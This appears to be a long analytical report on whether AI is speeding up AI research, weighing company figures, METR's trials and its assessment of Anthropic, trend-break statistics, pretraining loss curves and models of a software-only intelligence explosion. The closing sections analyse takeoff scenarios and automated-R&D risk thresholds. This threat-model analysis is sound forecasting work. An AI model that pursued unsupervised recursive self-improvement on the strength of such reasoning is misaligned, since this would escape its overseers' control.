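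Estimates of how much work AI does also depend on what counts as AI doing the work. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI generated 25 per cent of Google's new code in October 2024, 50 per cent by autumn 2025 and 75 per cent in 2026, with people reviewing the results. But Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88 per cent of code changes at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, still needed a person to steer or contribute in October 2026. Both figures can be true because a model can write every line of a change that a person planned and corrected.

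| Measure | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | How far people have stopped writing code by hand | Whether the code is useful, and all the work besides coding |
| Code per engineer | Growth in the volume of code | Wordier code, and code that nobody needed |
| Share of research that AI leads | How much work needs only supervision | How long supervision takes, and how much the work contributes |
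| Staff estimates | Gains across a whole job | How fast the same people would have worked without AI |
| Controlled trials | Whether AI caused a change in speed | People who refuse to take part, and tasks they hold back |
| Task benchmarks | What a model can do on a set problem | Choosing the problem and judging whether the answer matters |

### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most figures. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's code in May 2026, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of that year as in 2024. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), citing the company's October securities filing, reports that Claude's share had passed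 90 per cent and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If both figures use the same definition, daily code per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, and it is hard to believe that useful research grew as much.

In September Anthropic introduced a measure of AI's role in its R&D work that covers more than code. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports the main result, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated each kind on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task if it can do most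 of the work from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

By August Claude led about 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent, and did none of it fully autonomously. The rise is large even if the exact level is uncertain. But Claude rated its own contribution, and a systematic bias in its judgement would affect every category.

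OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than humans had worked. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices. Running time is a poor measure of output, since an agent can spend eight hours on a failed approach. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main internal technical support channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours, which is better evidence that agents are replacing some human help.

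OpenAI also found that its agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. But someone had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, so his remark could be true even if people steer most of the work. The remark is harder to reconcile with the October report, and it included no measurement that could explain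 the difference.

### What staff believe

When staff estimate their own productivity, they can include work that isn't recorded in a code database. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

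A broader survey by METR (2026) suggests why. At the median, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question. People can do many more tasks in a day without the extra tasks being as worthwhile. METR's own staff gave lower estimates of value than any other group surveyed, perhaps because they knew METR had previously found that developers overestimated the benefit.

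### What controlled trials found

METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. But the developers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster.

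METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced completion time by 18 per cent for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for the 47 new developers (interval from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase), but both intervals include zero effect.

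METR thinks these results understate the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Of those who joined, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI would halve the time needed for 40 of them and save 5 per cent on the rest. AI would save 23 hours, but if the developer keeps the first group of tasks out of the trial, the researchers will measure a saving of only 5 per cent. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some evidence that, even among the tasks developers did submit, AI saved more time on those they had expected it to shorten substantially. The speed-up was 12 per cent on those tasks,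 compared with an average of 6 per cent overall.

Agents also make productivity gains harder to measure because developers can run several at once. If someone supervises three agents on three tasks, each task may take as long as before while three times as much gets done. A trial that records time per task would miss the gain. METR is considering trials that assign each person to work entirely with or without AI, which would prevent people from withholding particular tasks from the trial but might make recruitment even harder.

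The 2025 result is therefore good evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them, but it is out of date as an estimate of the effect. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up. Epoch AI's analysis of the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also suggests a speedup. Epoch AI asked three AI models how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By their estimates, on a small but growing share of days, one person's contributions would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. These estimates may be wrong, and even accurate ones wouldn't show that research had sped up, because the code is for a product.

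### The bottleneck arithmetic

If AI saves a fraction *s* of the time that research takes, and the mix of work stays the same, then

speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of research time and AI does 90 per cent of the coding without using any human time, the share of research time saved, *s*, is 0.45. Coding then runs ten times as fast, but research as a whole runs only about 1.8 times as fast.

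| What AI does | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| 90% of coding, at no cost in human time | 1.8 |
| 90% of coding, but checking it takes a fifth as long as writing it did | 1.6 |
| All coding, at no cost in human time | 2.0 |
| 26% of all research work, at no cost in human time | 1.35 |
| 90% of all research work, at no cost in human time | 10 |

The Decoder reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In the first row, work other than coding takes up 91 per cent of the remaining time, so further improvements in coding would save little time.

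The factor of 1.35 is an unreliable estimate of Anthropic's actual speed-up. Supervision takes time, which would lower the factor, but Claude also collaborates on roughly another 64 per cent of the work. If Claude halved the human time spent on that part, the factor would be 2.4.

The formula also assumes that researchers keep doing the same things in the same proportions. When AI makes code easier to write, they write code they would never have written by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors at Anthropic a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were valuable, but AI didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because nobody would have spent four years on them.

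Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to account for this with a standard economic model in which people move their effort to wherever it is most useful. Some of Kwa's colleagues dispute the assumptions. In the simplest version, if code output rises by a factor *M* and coding used to take a share β of a researcher's time, the researcher's total output rises by

U = M^β

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is 2.8. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5, to allow for code that is longer than necessary or barely useful, such as a web page showing how a project's tasks depend on each other. Research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the overall pace rises only as *U* to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same, so a *U* of 2.8 speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8. This matches the first row of the table by coincidence, since the limit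 in that row is human time.

Kwa's estimate barely depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work, which is part of its appeal. An eightfold rise in code gives a *U* between 2.7 and 3 across a wide range of assumptions. But for the 45-fold rise that Anthropic reported later, the same range of assumptions gives a *U* anywhere from 3.7 to 12, or an overall speed-up of two to four times. In its August risk report, published in the middle of that quarter, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's later estimate, based on model performance, was about twofold. Much of the extra code therefore probably contributed little to research.

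Running more experiments in parallel could speed up research even if it saves researchers no time. If one experiment in 50 produces a useful improvement, a researcher who runs two a week finds one about every 25 weeks. If agents set up and monitor ten a week, the researcher finds one about every five weeks. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

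Better ideas would help by reducing the number of experiments a researcher needs. The bottleneck formula counts choosing experiments as work that AI doesn't affect, so evidence that AI can choose them well would matter more than another rise in the share of code it writes.

### Whether AI can choose the next step

AI is already very good at research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

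Anthropic also gave a team of Claude agents the more open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed all their own experiments and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

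To study judgement more directly, Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher took a wrong turn during a real investigation. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the investigation ended, compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent. The improvement between models is more informative than either score, because Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor. Winning 64 per cent of these comparisons doesn't mean that Claude's judgement is better than a researcher's overall.

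Anthropic argues that AI may not need great research judgement, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The bottleneck formula partly supports this argument. If setting directions took 5 per cent of research time and AI did everything else, research could run 20 times as fast with people still making all the big decisions. But this assumes that good directions remain as easy to find when researchers need 20 times as many, and that there is enough computing power to test them. OpenAI's usage data suggest that people haven't handed over much of the work of setting directions so far, since high-level planning is still a minimal share of what its agents write.

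### What researchers expected

Field and colleagues interviewed the 25 researchers in August and September 2025, before most of these figures existed. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes over research. Field and colleagues divide this path into three stages. AI first speeds up people who still check everything, then handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. The reports from Anthropic and OpenAI a year later fit the middle stage.

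The researchers disagreed about what would happen after that. Those at leading AI companies took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. They may have better information, or people who already take explosive growth seriously may be more likely to work at such companies. The sample wasn't random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of whom they found through papers or workshops on self-improvement, and only 25 took part.

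Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use. One reason was that a company might gain more by using its computing power for research labour than by selling it as a product. If they are right, outsiders will have to rely even more on the companies' own figures as the feedback loop gets stronger.

### Grades and missing steps

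"AI speeds up AI research" gets the grade *frontier demonstration in leading general models*. The evidence from Anthropic and OpenAI is fairly strong that AI helps, but much weaker on how much. A speedup of about two times is more plausible than one matching the eightfold or 45-fold growth in code. The evidence still lacks a controlled measurement of finished research. A company could randomly assign comparable projects to teams using either its newest model or one from a year earlier, give all teams the same computing power, and count the improvements that reach its main models.

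"AI does AI research unaided" is rated only *narrow demonstration in a full-size system*, based on the experiment on weak supervision. The evidence does not include AI systems choosing a research problem, deciding how to measure success, running the experiments and improving a frontier model, all without a person correcting them along the way.

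## Has frontier progress sped up?

Company records are consistent with a wide range of estimates for how much AI speeds up research, but outsiders can also look at the models that research produces. If AI were making research much faster, the best models should have begun to improve faster, and a graph of their scores over time should bend upwards. A bend could have other causes, but without one it would be hard to argue that a self-improvement loop is already running at full strength.

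Very large jumps are rare in the history of technology. AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Many of the trends were chosen because someone suspected a jump, so jumps this large are probably rarer across all technology. By comparison, a field that progresses at twice its usual pace for a year ends up only one year ahead of its trend. The survey is therefore a reason to doubt a sudden leap to superintelligence, but not to doubt that AI progress could double its pace.

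### How to test for a bend

The analyst chooses a measure, such as the ECI, and plots each model's score against its release date. A straight line through the points represents steady progress. The alternative is a line that changes slope once:

score = a + bt + c · max(0, t − t₀)

Here *t* is time in years and *t*₀ is the breakpoint. The score rises by *b* per year before the breakpoint and by *b* + *c* per year after it, so the pace changes by a factor of (*b* + *c*) / *b*.

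The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because it has two extra numbers to adjust. A common way to correct for this is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n · ln(squared error / n) + p · ln n

where *n* is the number of models and *p* the number of adjustable numbers. The line with the lower BIC wins. With 13 models, the bent line has to cut the squared error by about a third to win. With six models, it has to cut it by 45 per cent.

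To test whether AI progress had accelerated, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It checked how well each predicted the next six months, which is a harder test than fitting existing data, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It also dropped observations in turn to see whether a different curve would do best. On the three measures where progress sped up, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves predicted about as well, so the data don't determine the current growth rate.

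The fourth measure, WeirdML, had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so its straight line is weaker evidence of steady progress than it looks.

### What can create or hide a bend

Analysts usually look for a breakpoint because they have already seen something odd in the data, and a search over many possible breakpoints will often find one by chance. Simulations by Ho and colleagues produced enough false alarms to show that this is a serious problem.

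Time horizons show the trouble with small samples. *METR Time Horizons* puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, a doubling roughly every three and a half months, compared with about threefold a year before 2024. The first sign of that speed-up came from six data points. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) discussed Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five for Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. That increase implies a doubling every two months. But the 95 per cent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had nearly saturated the test, which had few tasks that were long enough. Even if the Opus 4.5 figure were exact, the doubling time could be anything from three weeks to two and a half years.

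Whether progress appears to speed up also depends on the units. A time horizon that doubles at regular intervals is a straight line on a logarithmic axis and a steep curve on an ordinary one. An index like the ECI has no natural unit. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 may not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If later points on the scale are easier to gain, steady progress will look like acceleration. This is a bigger problem for claims like "1.9 times as fast" than for comparisons between companies over the same range of scores. Lewis adds that the ECI and time horizons may have sped up together in 2024 because both depend on similar benchmarks, in which case neither trend independently confirms the other.

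A change in the mix of companies can also make their combined revenue grow faster. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI grew three- to fourfold a year throughout, and Anthropic about tenfold. If one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, although each company's growth rate stays the same.

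Leaving out unreleased models can hide an acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could reasonably conclude that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks that conclusion no longer holds once the internal models are included.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

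METR had access to those internal results. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It accepted free tokens but no payment.

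Its main evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95 per cent interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
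| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The interval accounts for random noise only if the main analysis is the right one. The third row better shows how much to trust the result, and the lower end of its range is barely an acceleration. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

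METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the extra 0.9, the pace without the additional AI help would have been about 1.18. That help would then have made research about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 / 1.18), rather than 1.9 times. Starting from the all-developer figure of 1.4, the factor would be about 1.3. Neither is close to the tenfold speed-up in the earlier five-week example.

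Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not explain the acceleration. Consistent with this, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later said that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single training run, and often far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). That is under five times the estimate for GPT-4, which came out in early 2023. Most of the improvement since then must have come from something other than larger training runs.

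Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep information from competitors. METR could disclose the redactions and describe some of what they covered. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not settle the question.

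Some of what Anthropic redacted from its August risk report, which put the company's speed-up below two, has become known. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models of mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

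### Was Anthropic only catching up?

The blogger nostalgebraist objects that the bend in Anthropic's progress is the 2024 speed-up from reasoning models, which reached the company late. On this view, other developers got most of the gain from reinforcement learning before Anthropic did, and its later rise is not new evidence about AI doing research.

Catching up would have an effect of about the right size. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives AECI scores of 140 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and 149 for OpenAI's o3, from that April. If the usual pace is 14 points a year, as it has been for the ECI since reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic closed that nine-point gap in one year, it would have gained 23 points, or 1.6 times the usual pace, without anyone's research getting faster. This calculation is rough, because the gap may have been smaller by October 2025 and the two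 indices may not have identical units. But catching up could account for a large part of the 1.9, and it would also explain why the all-developer figure is lower.

METR offered two other explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

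The best reply to nostalgebraist is that Anthropic's pace should fall back to everyone else's once it has caught up. 机器之心 reports that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 scored clearly above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, so there was no sign of a slowdown by then, though one more model isn't much evidence. Catching up also can't explain a speedup at OpenAI, because OpenAI released the first reasoning models.

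### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's bend is in a different quantity, pretraining loss. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposes loss as a shared measure of progress. Loss has two advantages over a benchmark index. A model can't reach the maximum score the way it can on an exam, and reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, because developers measure loss on the base model before that stage of training.

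Cotra and Denain fitted a bent line to these figures and got a rate of 0.022 a year before February 2026 and 0.156 a year, about seven times as high, after it. They left OpenAI's latest internal model out of the fit. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the probability that the model typically gives the correct next token from 40 to 47 per cent.

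OpenAI expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months if the new pace lasts, but nearly three years at the old pace.

A sevenfold change in slope is hard to take at face value. If loss falls by a fixed amount for each tenfold increase in effective compute, then pretraining effective compute that was growing twelvefold a year before the break would have to grow by a factor of tens of millions a year afterwards. Nobody thinks that happened, so it is more likely that the earlier slope understates what OpenAI knew how to do.

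The same pattern seems to hold for individual models. GPT-4o and o3 had losses of about 0.904 and 0.902, hardly better than GPT-4, while GPT-4.5 reached 0.876 in February 2025. OpenAI then went back to models with less pretraining. Among record-setting models, loss fell from 0.99 in 2022 to 0.876 in early 2025, or about 0.04 to 0.05 a year. It then fell to 0.76 by November 2026 at the latest, or at least 0.066 a year. By this measure, the pace rose by roughly half, or perhaps doubled. Four approximate values can't support a precise ratio, and GPT-4.5 was unusually large, but the choice of models clearly affects the result more than the uncertainty in either slope does.

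This fits gw's explanation of a research backlog combined with a compute overhang in the chips OpenAI already had. The timing also supports it, because a model released in February 2026 would have begun training months earlier, and OpenAI's agents did not work more hours than its researchers until June. AI help may have contributed to the later models, but it probably doesn't explain the start of the bend.

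Another, more mundane possibility is that AI models wrote some of the OpenAI code used to measure loss. Newer models trained on similar AI-written code might then predict that code better without being better at predicting anything else.

A real improvement in loss may not produce an equal improvement in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and o3 had similar losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much of the progress in reasoning models with public weights is not reflected in loss. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores still rose 52 per cent as fast as they did at the open frontier (95 per cent interval 35 to 75). If the same share of OpenAI's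 progress were independent of loss, a sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement would make its ECI rise almost four times as fast. METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers makes an acceleration that large seem unlikely, although the gains may take time to show up in benchmarks. Ivanov also cautions that the result may not transfer to closed models.

Despite these reservations, Raschka (2026) is right in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the record refutes the popular belief that pretraining had stopped yielding improvements.

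### Anthropic's loss curve

Two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. It also shows loss falling over time, and 机器之心 describes a large drop for the internal model of November 2026. Each company measures loss on its own code, so readers can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their levels.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as a basis for limits on AI development. In oaoage's summary of these drawbacks, loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training mixture or the test format, and capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140.

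The second drawback affects trend tests as well as regulation. If a company added more code to its training mixture in early 2026, its loss on code would fall sharply. Results on several kinds of text would reveal the change in mixture, because loss on ordinary prose should fall much less.

### Trends that bend less

The clearest report of steady progress comes from Google DeepMind, which said in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a constant rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. AI help could still have caused the acceleration at Anthropic and OpenAI, if DeepMind had handed less of its research over to AI than they had. The report is equally consistent with causes specific to those two companies. DeepMind also uses its own index, whose units may differ from the AECI's, so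 it could hide an acceleration that the AECI would show.

METR's next study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), looked at abilities that matter for AI research and added much longer and more open-ended tasks to the time-horizon tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. When AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, the staff found none of the evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

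A rating of "not useful" hides partial progress, as an all-or-nothing exam score does, so these results can't rule out steady improvement in judgement. But nobody has shown that judgement is improving faster than before. The measures that show a clear acceleration are mostly of mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, goes further and argues that time horizons misrepresent real work. An extrapolation from ECI scores put the frontier at 26.7 hours on 1 September, for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Naam calculates that this was 133 times the horizon OpenAI found in its researchers' use of agents (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's figure (about 9 minutes). OpenAI's horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation would predict.

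The difference in level matters less than it seems to. Researchers give agents vague requests and some that may be impossible, while benchmark designers try to avoid both. If this disadvantage is constant, it would lower the horizon without changing how fast it grows. The slow growth matters more, because it suggests that benchmark gains don't fully carry over to research. But it was measured over only a few months, and people may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

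### What would settle the cause

There is good evidence that progress sped up in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, at least in mathematics and code. It likely sped up again at Anthropic in 2026, and a speed-up that year is also visible in OpenAI's loss. The cause of the 2026 speed-up is still disputed, and the explanations may all be partly right because they concern different companies and measures.

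| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI help with research | The pace keeps rising as AI does more of the work, most of all where it does the most. | METR favours it for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, but Claude led under 1 per cent of the work as late as February 2026. |
| Anthropic catching up | Its pace falls back to that of other developers. | The all-developer estimate is lower, but a strong new internal model appeared in November. |
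| Stored research at OpenAI | Loss falls quickly over a few models, then returns to a slower trend. | The bend began before agents did much of OpenAI's research. |
| More training compute | The acceleration disappears among models trained with equal compute. | METR rejects it for Anthropic, while DeepMind gives it as one reason for Argon's score. |

METR attributes part of the late-2025 acceleration to causes other than AI, which is consistent with the small share of work that Claude led at the time.

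Another year of scores would help distinguish some of these explanations, because two of them predict a slowdown. Companies could provide better evidence sooner by regularly publishing test results for their internal models, along with training dates, the compute used, and loss on the same kinds of text each time. Researchers could then calculate how much compute each new method needs to reach a given loss, which would remove the effects of larger training runs and of decisions about which model to sell.

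To isolate AI's contribution, a company would also have to determine when it made its discoveries. If most of the ideas behind OpenAI's 2026 models came from before 2025, that would strongly support gw's explanation. If people and agents found most of them in 2026, and the rate of discovery rose with the amount of work agents did while computing power for experiments stayed level, AI help would be the better explanation.

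## Could automated AI research keep accelerating?

Even if AI help caused the whole speed-up of 2026, it could still run out. A software-only takeoff requires progress to keep accelerating on roughly the same number of chips after AI systems have taken over all the research. Better software lets those chips run more or better AI researchers, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find.

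Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example. An AI system writes one paper a month, and its first two papers double the efficiency of its software. After two months, the same hardware can run two such systems. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two systems finish it in six weeks, and progress speeds up. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The pace stays constant if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, which here means four papers for the second doubling.

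### The condition for acceleration

Economists have a standard model of research that captures both effects:

growth rate of S = c · L^λ · S^(−β)

Here *S* is software efficiency, *L* is the amount of research labour and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research at any one time. If twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, λ is 1. If they partly duplicate one another's work, it is lower. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (It has nothing to do with the β in Kwa's formula.)

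After full automation, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so *L* rises in proportion to *S*. Replacing *L* with *S* gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β)

Progress therefore speeds up as software improves if λ is greater than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Researchers usually express this as the ratio *r* = λ/β, called the returns to research effort, so the threshold is *r* = 1. When λ = 1, *r* is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

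An *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee a fast acceleration. If software efficiency triples yearly at the start, the number of years until the pace is ten times as high is

t = 0.9 / ((λ − β) · ln 3)

With λ = 1, the model gives these times:

| r | Time until the pace is tenfold | Time until software is a thousand times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Never | 39 years |
| 1.0 | Never | 6.3 years |
| 1.2 | 4.9 years | 3.7 years |
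| 1.9 | 1.7 years | 1.8 years |

The pace of progress increases tenfold once software is about 130 times as efficient if *r* = 1.9, but only once it is a million times as efficient if *r* = 1.2. After a million-fold gain, training a model like GPT-3 would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which is as much computation as a human brain does in five minutes by Epoch AI's estimate. Software could well approach a physical limit before becoming that efficient, and *r* would then fall below 1.

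The table also assumes that software progress continues at today's pace when AI research first becomes fully automated. Forethought expects it to jump at that point because the company would have far more researchers. It estimates that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and that the doubling time might fall to a month or two. A fivefold jump would divide every time in the table by five, so a thousandfold gain would take 15 months at *r* = 1 and nine months at *r* = 1.2. Even at *r* = 0.7, software that began by doubling in a month would improve about 30-fold in the first year. A fast takeoff therefore depends on the size of the first jump as well as on *r*.

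Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of progress would increase tenfold in about 1.5 years. They use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. Their first doubling takes 4.5 months, a rate of sixfold growth a year. If software only tripled yearly at the start, the same exponents would give 2.1 years, and also lowering λ to 1 with the same *r* would give 2.9 years. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the workforce makes progress 2.6 times as fast, and I find no support for that in the usual theory.

 
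*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets λ at 1 or less, because people who work at the same time get in one another's way.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research before full automation. As long as progress is fairly steady, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If both triple every year, *r* is 1.

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test each proposed change and record how much it raises the program's rating. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* converted these gains into equivalent savings in computation and measured effort by the number of tests. It estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could plausibly be above 1.

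For four other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress over several years, and it measured effort by counting the authors who published relevant work.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether a set of logical conditions can all hold | 3.5 |

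None of the four higher figures is significantly above 1. Some of them also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. The size of an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run a model, but the image-recognition figure concerns the compute needed to train one, and the reinforcement learning figure concerns how much experience a model needs. Epoch AI gave the most weight to Stockfish and concluded that the data were not strong evidence for an explosion from software alone.

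Eth and Davidson were more optimistic, arguing that these figures leave out gains from post-training and from entirely new abilities, each of which might double *r*. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2 because automated researchers might not have the growing computing power that past researchers had. Both adjustments are judgements, and the final range runs from one halving below 1 to one doubling above it.

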